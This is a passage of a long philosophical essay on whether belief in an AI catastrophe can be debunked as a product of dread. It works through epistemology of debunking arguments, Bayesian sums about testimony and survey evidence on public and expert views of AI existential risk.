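The programmer will probably contest the first premise. She may say that she became frightened only after she read the arguments and found them convincing. A patient who learns that she has a tumor is also frightened, but her fear didn't produce the diagnosis. The debunker needs evidence about the programmer, or about people like her, to show that the fear came first.

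He also has to decide what "explains" means. It might mean only that she would never have formed the belief without the dread. But a biologist might never have learned about cells without a charming teacher, and this is no reason to doubt what she knows. The dread could likewise have led the programmer to start reading about AI. For the explanation to count against her belief, the debunker has to show that the dread took the place of good reasons or affected how she judged them.

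The second premise is difficult for both sides, because "dread" could refer to a broad process or a narrow one. McBrayer describes the same problem with a mental mechanism that some psychologists use to explain belief in gods. It makes people quick to suspect that someone is there when they hear rustling in the bushes. The mechanism is quite reliable if we judge it by how often it detects other people, but terrible if we judge it only by the fairies, goblins and demons it has led people to believe in.

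The programmer will prefer to count all the times fear has kept people away from cliffs and angry dogs, while the debunker will prefer to count only predictions of the end of the world. The debunker's count is flawed because nobody would be left to record a prediction of human extinction that came true. A list of past extinction predictions can therefore contain only failed ones, however good the reasons for making them were.

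Much of the public dispute is about the third premise. The programmer can cite instrumental convergence, for example, or how quickly AI has improved, and the debunker can reply that these arguments are bad. Pinker says this about many of them, and if he is right, the third premise may well be true. But a critic who has shown that the arguments are bad has done the sum, as Lewis asked, and hardly needs to mention dread. If the arguments are clearly good, the dread doesn't matter either. The psychological explanation is most useful to people who can't judge the arguments themselves.

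### Does the cause do the damage?

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless use of his title phrase. He believes that a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

White distinguishes two ways a less flattering explanation could debunk a belief. A blocking explanation prevents the belief from ever being justified, even if the person never hears of the explanation. For example, a gambler whose desire to win makes him believe that his number will come up is unjustified from the start. An undermining explanation removes a person's existing justification once she learns of it. For example, a woman who reads the temperature off a thermometer that has always worked is justified in believing the reading until someone tells her that the thermometer broke that morning.

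The debunker could be making either claim about the programmer. If dread kept her belief from being justified, she never had a good reason for it, whether or not she has heard of the debunker. If he means that learning about the dread should undermine a belief she was entitled to hold, he has to give her good reason to accept his explanation, and a stranger's guess about her childhood isn't enough.

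White doubts that facts about what caused a belief undermine it by themselves. The gambler has no good grounds for his belief, and tracing it to his wishes may undermine it by revealing this. If he also knew that someone had rigged the wheel in his favor, he would have good grounds, and his wishes would no longer count against his belief.

The undermining cases are harder, and White discusses a real one. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. Cohen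 accepted it, and it disturbed him that he seemed to do so because he had gone to Oxford.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reports that White thinks any real threat to Cohen's belief comes from disagreement. Intelligent people with the same arguments have reached the opposite conclusion, and that would be a problem for Cohen however he had formed his belief. White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it did, they would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that this worry is also about disagreement.

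If White is right, psychological debunking adds little to the dispute about AI. Pinker and Alexander already know that they disagree, and their disagreement alone doesn't favor either of them. The debunker wants an explanation that counts against the people who fear AI but not against their critics.

Vavova thinks White has confused a belief's suspicious origin with disagreement about it, because the two often occur together. Suppose a dictator has brainwashed everyone in the country into believing the same thing. Nobody disagrees, yet anyone who finds out about the brainwashing has reason to doubt the belief. In her view, people should worry about evidence that they have made a mistake, and disagreement and a suspicious origin are two different kinds of such evidence.

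### Possible error and probable error

Vavova's main example is an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. At home she finds an email from the experimenters. They had put subliminal messages in the video for half of the participants, and everyone who saw those messages came away convinced. The experimenters can't tell her which group she was in.

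The participant should be less sure about the puppy. She can't argue that because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been lucky enough to see the ordinary video. But the experimenter can reasonably say, "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" It's possible that someone secretly primed the experimenter too, but the experimenter has no evidence of this, while the participant has evidence of a 50 percent chance that she was primed.

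Vavova makes the same point with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that they might both be brains in vats, with someone stimulating them to experience drinking coffee. In the other, the friend confesses that yesterday she flipped a coin to decide whether to put the listener's brain in a vat. Only the confession gives the listener a new reason to worry, since the first remark just raises a familiar philosophical puzzle.

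She draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from such cases. Under this principle, to the extent that people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something, they must revise their confidence accordingly, as far as they can. "Mistaken" here includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as wrong. The reason must be independent of the disputed belief and of the arguments and evidence for it.

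When a critic tells the programmer that she might just be frightened, his remark is like telling her that she might be a brain in a vat. The experiments on electric shocks and arsenic are a little more like the coin flip, but they involve other people and other dangers. A study would be much closer to the coin flip if researchers gave two groups the same arguments about AI, showed one group a frightening film first, and found that the film doubled the number who were convinced. If the programmer had watched that film the night before she read the arguments, she would have good reason to be less confident.

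The independence requirement applies to both sides. The programmer can't defend her belief by arguing that AI really is dangerous and that her fear must therefore have led her to the truth. Likewise, a critic can't assume the scenarios are absurd, infer that only irrational people could believe them, and then cite that irrationality as a further reason for doubt. Bulver made the critic's mistake when he used his view of the disputed question to judge the people who disagreed with him.

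Vavova rejects the stricter demand that the programmer show, on independent grounds, that her fear has not misled her. Nobody can show on independent grounds that she isn't a brain in a vat, so a general rule like this would leave people with no beliefs. Under Vavova's principle, people can keep their beliefs until they have good reason to think they have gone wrong. This also helps the debunker, who would otherwise have to prove that no hidden wish had produced his optimism.

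Vavova's principle seems to conflict with McBrayer's treatment of the historian. She tells people to set aside their evidence for a belief when they judge whether they have gone wrong, while McBrayer lets the historian rely on her evidence to keep her belief. But the cases differ, because the pill gave the historian a belief without interfering with her reading of documents, whereas the subliminal messages affected how the participant read the data. The participant's impression that the data are overwhelming is therefore no longer a good sign that they are.

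So the programmer needs to know what her dread has affected. If it only led her to take up the subject, she can rely on the arguments as the historian relies on her documents. If it also made weak arguments seem strong to her, her sense that they are convincing isn't independent support. Lewis's advice to do the sum still applies, but someone else has to do it. She could ask a colleague who doesn't share her dread to examine the arguments, just as the participant could show the data on pets to someone who hadn't seen the video.

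### What the argument can deliver

Suppose the debunker establishes every premise against the programmer. Her belief that a catastrophe is likely is then unjustified, and she should give it up until she has better grounds. But she hasn't learned that a catastrophe is unlikely, just as the driver whose gauge wire is cut hasn't learned that her tank is empty. That driver doesn't know how much gas she has, so she shouldn't set off across a desert.

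The conclusion applies to the programmer and anyone else who formed the belief in the same way. It doesn't apply to a colleague who reached the same belief by a different route, and it doesn't affect the strength of the arguments the programmer read. People who believed in the danger only because she did should look for another reason.

Most real cases will be less complete. The dread may account for only part of the programmer's confidence, and a calm colleague may find some of her arguments sound. She should then become somewhat less confident, but Kahane's premises don't settle by how much, because they lead only to a verdict of "unjustified". Vavova doesn't offer a general figure either. She thinks the right reduction depends on how strong the evidence of a bad influence is and how large the influence's effect was. She also thinks that someone who knows she has been influenced, but not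 in which direction, may be unable to correct for it at all.

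## How much should a debunking explanation lower one's confidence?

Kahane's verdict of "unjustified" leaves open how much confidence should fall, but probability theory can supply an amount. Suppose the programmer tells her neighbor that AI is heading for a catastrophe. He can't judge the arguments, but she works with computers, so he takes her word as some evidence. A critic then tells him that she believes this only because she is frightened.

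In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo treats a moral intuition as evidence and uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to work out how much weight it keeps after a debunking explanation. The neighbor can assess the programmer's word the same way.

### The neighbor's sum

Before she speaks, he puts the chance that the danger is real at 5 percent. (All the neighbor's figures are invented, and this one is not an estimate of the actual risk.) He thinks she is a reliable judge who would sound the alarm 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Her alarm is therefore four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, which means it has a likelihood ratio of 4. He converts his 5 percent to odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies the first number by 4. The result is odds of 4 to 19, which is 4 chances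 in 23, or about 17 percent.

After hearing the critic, he decides there was an even chance, before she raised the alarm, that she was too frightened to judge. He assumes a frightened person would raise the alarm 60 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real. Averaging the two possibilities gives a 70 percent chance of an alarm if the danger is real and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. The ratio falls to 1.75, and his estimate that the danger is real falls to about 8 percent. If he becomes certain that she spoke from fear, the chance of an alarm is 60 percent either way, so the ratio is 1 and his estimate returns to 5 percent.

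He doesn't go to zero, for the same reason that a cut gauge wire doesn't mean an empty tank.

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) argue in *Debunking Debunking* that a justification is debunked exactly when the person learns that it is no more probable if the belief is true than if it is false. The programmer's word is 1.75 times as probable if the belief is true, so by that test it is weakened but not debunked.

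The calculation starts from 5 percent, which Yeo treats as a probability both sides accept for the sake of argument, but they may not accept the same one. If the neighbor had started at 30 percent, he would have risen to 63 percent on the word of a reliable judge and returned to 30 when he learned that she was only frightened. Two people can therefore agree on how much her fear weakens her testimony and still disagree about the risk from AI. And if the neighbor's 5 percent came from an earlier talk with an equally frightened friend, the critic can challenge that figure too.

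### Trusting her less because of what she said

The even chance in the neighbor's sum is the chance before she spoke. Once she has spoken, he should suspect fear more strongly. He thinks the danger improbable, so he would expect a reliable judge to sound the alarm only 23 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a frightened person. Hearing the alarm raises the chance that she is frightened from 50 to 72 percent. The 8 percent already allows for this. (If he still thinks fear is only an even chance after taking her alarm into account, the answer is about 11 percent.)

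In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compare models in which a listener revises her opinions of a claim and its source together. In their example, Anna believes that vaccines don't cause autism and sees an acquaintance endorse the claim that they do. She should trust the acquaintance less. If she had thought him highly reliable, she should also become less sure that vaccines don't cause autism.

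A listener who already thought the danger was 90 percent likely to be real would instead become slightly less inclined to think the programmer was frightened after hearing her, because he would expect a reliable judge to sound the alarm 74 percent of the time. Even if everyone reasons correctly, people who doubt the danger will find psychological explanations of the alarm more plausible than people who accept it do. Under Vavova's independence requirement, a diagnosis that rests partly on doubt about the danger can't count as a further reason for that doubt.

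### Explanations that do more damage, or none

Some debunkers say, "You could easily have thought otherwise," which is what troubled G. A. Cohen about having gone to Oxford. Others say, "You would have thought so anyway." Yeo shows that the second complaint lowers confidence more for the same change in percentage points. Suppose the neighbor learns that the programmer would notice a real danger only 50 percent of the time, instead of the 80 he had assumed. His confidence drops from 17 percent to about 12. If he learns instead that she would raise a false alarm 50 percent of the time rather than 20, it drops to about 8. A critic who wants to discredit the programmer should therefore try to show that a harmless technology would have alarmed her just as much.

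The effect also depends on how much weight the listener had given her word. If he had never counted alarm about AI as evidence, the explanation gives him no reason to lower his confidence. Yeo points out that a debunking story can even raise someone's confidence. For example, a cynic who was certain that every such alarm came from fear would have stayed at 5 percent. If the critic's evidence persuades him that there was only an even chance that this one did, he should move up to 8 percent.

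### Below the starting point

The neighbor's estimate will fall below 5 percent only if the evidence has a ratio below 1. Suppose that frightened people sound the alarm 30 percent of the time when a danger is real and 60 percent of the time when it isn't. The ratio is then 0.5, and his estimate falls to about 2.6 percent.

It is hard to think of a fear that is evidence against the danger feared. Bourget and Mendelovici describe a professor, Fred, who tends to block his best students from getting into a graduate program. An A+ from Fred is a sign that Vera is a good student, and good students usually get in, but her A+ is evidence that she won't, because Fred is likely to block her. Fear of a technology could work similarly if it reliably led governments to make the technology safe. Widespread alarm would then be a sign that no catastrophe was coming, but a critic could hardly use this to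 tell people to stop being alarmed, since their alarm would be what led governments to act.

A process can produce mostly false beliefs and still have a ratio above 1. *Debunking Arguments against Theistic Belief*, a textbook chapter, describes the charge that the process behind religious belief produces more false beliefs than true ones. That charge need not count against the belief itself. At a starting chance of 5 percent, even the reliable judge's alarms are false 19 times out of 23, yet each one more than triples the neighbor's estimate. Yeo gives a similar medical example. A fifth of a doctor's patients have a disease, and her test comes back positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy. A patient who tests positive is still probably healthy, but the chance of disease has risen from 20 to 43 percent.

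This is why failed predictions of doom, like the eight-ball's answers, aren't evidence of safety by themselves. To get a likelihood ratio from them, the critic would also have to know how often people sound the alarm when the danger is real. He might infer this from his own view that the danger is absurd, reasoning that anyone who keeps insisting on something absurd must be less reliable than a coin toss. Erik Olsson's model, one of those that Merdes and colleagues examine, allows something similar. A listener's starting opinion can lead him to treat a source as systematically wrong, and so to count its reports as evidence for the opposite. Merdes and colleagues consider it a problem that the starting opinion can decide which side a report supports.

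A more ordinary reason to go below 5 percent is that expected evidence is missing. Suppose the neighbor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the safety staff at the programmer's company would have written a warning if the danger were real, and a 20 percent chance if it weren't. He asks and learns that there is no warning. The chance of that was 40 percent if the danger is real and 80 percent if it isn't, so the ratio is again 0.5. His confidence falls from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent.

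Critics who say that believers have nothing but dread may be reasoning that if clever people have worried about AI for years and can still offer only their fear, perhaps there is no better evidence to find. This argument is respectable, but it works only if someone has looked for better evidence where it would be. The psychological explanation may prompt the neighbor to ask about the warning, but he can't learn the answer from it.

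### Someone who has read the arguments

The programmer has a colleague who also started at 5 percent. She has read the arguments herself and judges that arguments this good are four times as likely to exist if the danger is real than if it isn't, so she arrives at 17 percent, as the neighbor did. When both learn for certain that the programmer spoke from fear, the neighbor goes back to 5 percent, but the colleague stays at 17 because she never relied on the programmer's word.

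Suppose she had heard the programmer's warning as well. It would be a mistake to multiply by four twice. If the programmer's alarm was only a response to the same arguments, someone who has already weighed them learns nothing more from it, and so has no reason to lower her confidence when a critic explains it away. Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* discusses this problem and points out that knowing a claim would be 90 percent likely given one piece of evidence alone, and 9 percent likely given another alone, isn't enough to determine how likely it is given both.

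Most people who have read about AI have followed some of the arguments and taken others on trust. If the arguments a reader can follow have a likelihood ratio of 3, and her trust in the people making the other arguments raises the total to 4, then losing all of that trust lowers her confidence from 17 percent to about 14 percent.

It can be hard to tell which kind of support one has. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes being persuaded by an argument from being persuaded by how someone argues. A novice who sees one expert answer every objection while another leaves some unanswered may reasonably infer that the first knows more. But this inference is about the speaker, so an explanation of the speaker's performance can undo it. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching. A reader who sided with Pinker or Alexander because that writer seemed better at answering the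 other relied partly on this sort of evidence.

Like McBrayer's historian, the programmer may have good evidence for a belief with a bad cause. Bourget and Mendelovici argue that such evidence can justify a belief even if it plays no part in sustaining the belief. A childhood fear might keep the programmer convinced no matter what she read, even if she also had good arguments. Her neighbor should still give her warning no weight, because she would have given it without those arguments.

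### Many believers, one fear

If ten programmers warn of an AI catastrophe, the neighbor may feel that the critic has much more to explain. Whether the neighbor is right depends on why the programmers agree. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumor that a listener hears from several people who all got it from the same source. The number of people who agree doesn't tell the listener much in either case.

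Suppose first that each programmer has her own separate even chance of being frightened. The ratio for each alarm is 1.75, and the neighbor can multiply the ratios together. Now suppose there is a single even chance covering all of them. Either they are all reliable judges who reached their views independently, or they all saw the same film, which had a 60 percent chance of setting off the whole group whatever the truth. These are his results when every programmer in the group sounds the alarm:

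| Programmers sounding the alarm | Separate fears | One shared fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 46.3% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 93.4% | 5.8% |

If a single influence, such as a frightening film, could have alarmed everyone in a group, ten people's alarm can be weaker evidence of danger than one person's. Ten independent judges who each miss a real danger a fifth of the time will all sound the alarm only about 11 percent of the time, so unanimous alarm is much better explained by the film. Real groups are rarely so uniform, and a few dissenters would make an influence that alarms everyone less plausible. Still, showing that one influence reached all the believers weakens their combined evidence far more than showing that each of them is a little anxious.

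People who follow others can still add evidence. Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent believers is not true in general. One reason to doubt it is that followers may choose whom to follow. If a colleague repeats 90 percent of the programmer's true warnings but only 60 percent of her false ones, the colleague's agreement multiplies the original ratio of 4 by 1.5, raising the neighbor's confidence from 17 percent to 24. Weatherson's *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) similarly concludes that nobody can say how to combine two experts' opinions without knowing how the experts are related.

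Debunkers can also double-count, by treating two explanations of the same fear as separate reasons to doubt it. A critic may say that the programmer is afraid because of films, and then that people like such films because their ancestors needed to watch for predators. Yeo argues that once we know how unreliable the immediate cause of a belief is, learning what produced that cause shouldn't lower our confidence any further.

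### Can the programmer do the same sum about herself?

The neighbor treats the programmer as a source that may be unreliable. The programmer is in a harder position because she has to doubt her own reading of the arguments.

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, uses the example of a cargo pilot flying from London to Philadelphia to explain the difficulty. Her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. At first she thinks it's fifty-fifty, but after working through her dial readings she becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, and that pilots in this state feel normal but do no better than chance at such reasoning. In fact she doesn't have hypoxia and has reasoned well, but she has every reason to trust ground control.

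Many philosophers, including Vavova, think the pilot's confidence should return to about 50 percent. The neighbor's rule doesn't give this result. He could say in advance how much weight to give a frightened person's alarm. If someone had asked the pilot before takeoff, she should have said that such readings make it very likely that the fuel will last, and that the state of her brain during the flight doesn't affect how far the plane can go. If she keeps that opinion and adds the news from ground control, she stays confident.

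The pilot might instead treat her own reasoning as an instrument. Her evidence would then include the fact that she concluded that the dials support having enough fuel. News of the hypoxia would cancel this evidence, just as news of the cut wire canceled the reading on the gas gauge. Schoenfield argues that this fails if the instrument is supposed to detect what it is rational to believe. The news can take the pilot back to 50 percent only if she started with no view about which conclusion the dials support. But then the dials alone don't make it rational for her to be confident either way. A pilot who understood this couldn't conclude that they do, so she would have no conclusion for the news to cancel.

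Schoenfield sketches a solution that distinguishes the confidence the pilot would report offhand from the confidence she would reach after careful thought. Offhand, she has no idea about the fuel. She normally defers to her careful thinking, but the hypoxia gives her a reason to stop. This explains why she becomes less confident, but it no longer treats her as uncertain about what rationality requires.

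Other philosophers reject the 50 percent verdict or explain it differently. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, discusses an argument by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that evidence about one's own reasoning has only limited power to defeat a belief. DiPaolo, in *Higher-Order Defeat is Object-Independent*, argues that when such evidence defeats a belief, it does so by giving a reason against being in that state of mind rather than by being evidence about the subject of the belief. In an earlier paper, *Deferring to Doubt* (2022), Schoenfield suggested that thinking aimed at truth or accuracy can't settle whether to give up a belief in such cases.

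The dispute matters to the programmer if she learns that dread made her reading of the arguments no better than chance. On Vavova's view, she should return to the confidence she had before she read them, even if she read them correctly. On the opposing view, she may keep her current confidence if she read them correctly, but she can't tell from her own point of view whether she did. On either view, her neighbor should give her word no weight.

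Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that learning of a suspicious influence on a belief sometimes gives people a reason to investigate without giving them enough reason to change their minds. He imagines Jane, who has concluded from documents in a library that Catherine the Great sang Homer in the bath. She hears that someone has replaced documents with forgeries in one of the city's more than 800 libraries. Yarandi thinks she can keep her belief but has a reason to phone the library she used. When she does, she learns that more than 90 percent of its historical documents were already forgeries when she began her research, so she has to give up the belief.

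The neighbor's arithmetic is compatible with this. If every library is equally likely to be the one with the forgeries, the first piece of news should lower Jane's confidence by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but phoning to check takes little effort. Yarandi's advice not to revise fits the programmer if all she has heard is a stranger's remark that people like her are easily frightened. If she has good evidence of a 50% chance that fear distorted her reading, she should lower her confidence now, and she still has reason to find out whether it did.

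## Do dread and probability neglect really cause belief in AI catastrophe?

The neighbor gave the programmer an even chance of being too frightened to judge, but only because the example needed a number. A critic who says that real people expect an AI catastrophe because they are frightened needs evidence for that causal premise, and there isn't much. Pollsters have asked people whether they expect a catastrophe and how worried they are, but hardly anyone has tested whether the worry causes the expectation.

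### What the critic should expect to find

Probability neglect predicts that people's worry about AI catastrophe will depend little on how likely they think it is. If researchers asked people for both an estimate and a level of worry, those who said 1 percent should be almost as worried as those who said 50. But probability neglect can't by itself explain why someone puts the chance at 10 percent.

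The affect heuristic could explain the 10 percent. It predicts that people who dislike AI will rate its risks higher, and its benefits lower, than people who like it. It also predicts that changing only how people feel about AI will change their estimates. The second prediction is the more useful test, because people may well dislike AI because they already think it is dangerous.

Davies and Roy-Stang make similar predictions in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). They suggest that people may think AI more dangerous just after watching a film about killer robots, and less dangerous after watching a cheerful film about AI. They also expect the same harm to worry people more when it comes from an AI they already dislike. They propose ways to test some of their predictions but have no data of their own.

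### Flat concern, but not much of it

The most direct test of whether people neglect probability when they think about extinction covers extinction from any cause, with AI as one example. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, and said it would have to be 30 percent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, just behind law and order and ahead of transportation.

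In one of their experiments, 568 Americans gave their own estimates. Some of them, chosen at random, first spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by how bad it would be. The median estimate was 12 percent without the training and 5 percent with it, but the two groups gave extinction almost the same priority. On a scale from −3 (put a current problem such as healthcare first) to +3 (put extinction first), they averaged −0.68 and −0.69.

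The trained group thought extinction less than half as likely but didn't care about it any less. Probability neglect predicts this insensitivity, but the strong emotion that is supposed to produce it was missing. Concern was modest at both probabilities, whereas people in the shock experiment offered far too much to avoid an unlikely shock. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but also consider it possible that the trained participants didn't know how to apply the lesson to extinction.

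The fall in the estimates may give critics a reason to ignore the numbers people give offhand. If fifteen minutes of practice can halve those numbers, they probably have little basis. But the fall isn't evidence that fear produced them.

### Frightening headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested what happens when people read about doom. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, or about benefits, or read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. (On a ten-point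 scale in the third, the evidence was weaker.)

A quarter of a point is a small effect, although people outside an experiment see more than five headlines. The bigger problem for the debunker is that a headline about a danger also gives readers a reason, good or bad, to believe the danger is real. Participants may have raised their ratings because they felt worse about AI or because they thought they had learned something.

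A general bad feeling about AI should make all its harms seem more likely, including those the headlines didn't mention. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings for present harms by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise on the same scale was 0.12 points and was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The ten-point scale showed no significant effect. The headlines mostly changed people's opinions about the topics they covered, which looks more like learning (or being misled) than a general bad feeling about AI.

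As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that changes only people's emotions and then measures their belief in AI catastrophe. To separate the effects of fear and information, researchers would have to frighten some people with something unrelated to AI, perhaps a film about a shipwreck, give everyone the same facts about AI, and then ask how likely a catastrophe is.

The closest evidence comes from a small part of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including a vivid, emotional account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally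 overstated" before and after reading. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was not significant, and the emotional text had about the same effect as the magazine article.

This counts a little against the idea that vivid writing makes experts believe in catastrophe. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experts may also resist this kind of writing. One participant complained that their text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

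### Which came first?

Other researchers have looked for links between fear and beliefs about AI without trying to change either. *Suspicious of AI?*, a 2025 study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, measured fear partly by asking people how much they agreed that they often felt scared for themselves "because of AI". Conspiracy beliefs aren't beliefs in catastrophe, but a similar study of beliefs in catastrophe would have the same problem, which is that people who say AI frightens them may be frightened because of their gloomy beliefs about it.

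Psychiatrists who write about anxiety over AI allow that fear and belief in catastrophe may each influence the other. According to *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a 2026 review, a habit of interpreting uncertain events as catastrophes and a low tolerance for uncertainty may both reinforce fears about human survival. These effects would support a debunking explanation of the belief. But the review also lists warnings from prominent experts among the things that can strengthen the fear, and a person who believes such a warning may become afraid as a result. Anxiety and belief in catastrophe would therefore be correlated even if fear had never led anyone to the belief. They could also be correlated if something else, such as reading a lot of bad news, caused both.

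The same question arises about apocalyptic thinking. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes research by Billet and colleagues in which participants who thought that the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw more risk in five kinds of global threat, including technological ones. These participants also supported more extreme action against the threats. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, names AI as one of them.

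These people may expect the end first and then find threats to fit, as a debunker could say, or they may have separately concluded that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI are all very dangerous. Someone who reached that conclusion would also tell a researcher that the end may be near and that humans are causing it, but her apocalyptic belief would summarize her views on the threats rather than produce them. The research also doesn't support the idea that expecting the end always leads to calls for action, since participants who thought that divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures.

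### Is the public frightened?

About half of Americans say AI is likely to destroy humanity. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions were to come true at some point in the future. For "AI will destroy humanity", 20 percent chose "very likely" and 34 percent "somewhat likely" (53 percent in total, because of rounding). If dread explains these answers, about half the country must feel some dread.

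YouGov didn't ask about fear of an AI catastrophe in that poll, but the answers to its other AI questions make widespread dread doubtful. Only 47 percent expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative. At least 6 percent therefore thought that AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't call its effect mostly negative. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24 percent must have said both.

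Some of this comes from the way people answer polls. For these predictions the published results show no "not sure" option, which 13 percent chose when YouGov offered it on AI's effect on humanity. People with no settled opinion may have picked "somewhat likely" because it sounded moderate. The phrase may also mean much less than an even chance to them. Coleman and colleagues asked for a number, and the median American said 5 percent for extinction from all causes within a century. (The YouGov question had no time limit, so the two results don't strictly conflict.)

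The answers don't fit the affect heuristic especially well either. Sixty percent thought it likely that AI would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13 percent expected both that and the destruction of humanity. These expectations are compatible, but people who judged AI by a single good or bad feeling should tend to accept one and reject the other. A proper test of the heuristic would compare the same people's answers about AI's risks, its benefits and how much they like AI, which the published totals don't allow.

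Polls that ask about worry get lower figures. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent of Americans said they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and only 14 percent were very concerned. More than 80 percent were concerned about misinformation and about privacy. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* describes a late 2024 YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in which 36 percent were concerned about AI specifically ending the human race.

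These were separate polls with different questions, so subtracting one figure from another wouldn't show how many people expect catastrophe but aren't very worried. Still, the polls suggest roughly the opposite of probability neglect, which would make people alarmed about something they considered unlikely. Many Americans seem to call the destruction of humanity likely but to be only mildly concerned about it.

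One writer got the same impression from their behavior. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts the polls with a march of about 300 people past AI companies' London offices that February, which its organizers described as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The article also cites a POLITICO poll from September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned, in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. It takes this as a rise in belief, but "moderate risk" is easier to agree to than "likely", so the comparison with the 53 percent from 2025 doesn't show that belief rose. Staying at home doesn't prove that someone is calm either, since a terrified person may see no point in marching.

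Dread is therefore a poor explanation for most of the public's stated belief in AI catastrophe. The affect heuristic could still explain it, because it requires only a faint dislike. Someone who finds AI a little creepy could tick "somewhat likely" without worrying about it.

If the dislike were unease about something unfamiliar, people who know AI well should be less concerned, and in these polls they aren't. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49 percent were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43 percent were concerned about technology in general causing human extinction, about the same as the public. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and someone who has read ten articles about AI killing people may feel they know a great deal.

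### What researchers believe, and who answers

Discrediting the public's answers does little to weaken the case that AI is dangerous, because few people who make that case rely on them. They are more likely to cite AI researchers. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority.

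This was the fourth survey in a series Grace has led since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered one version of the extinction question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Opinion may have changed between the two years, but the surveys have worded the question in several ways, which could account for some of the difference.

These researchers chose to work on AI, so it would be odd if most of them disliked it. But people can like a technology and still dread what it may become, and the percentages alone don't show how the researchers feel.

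To find out why experts disagree, Field surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the argument that commenters thought Pinker didn't know. The better people knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. The gap was larger on whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

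Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, that would weaken the debunker's case, because concern would depend partly on having encountered the arguments. But familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with answers about whether the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation (the correlation squared). The most concerned participants also knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, which a skeptic could argue is the knowledge that matters.

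Another possible explanation is that people who are already worried read about AI safety and so learn its vocabulary. About 9 percent of Field's participants were safety researchers, most from the same fellowship program that supported his survey. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. A few people with strong opinions and an expert vocabulary could produce much of a correlation as small as Field's.

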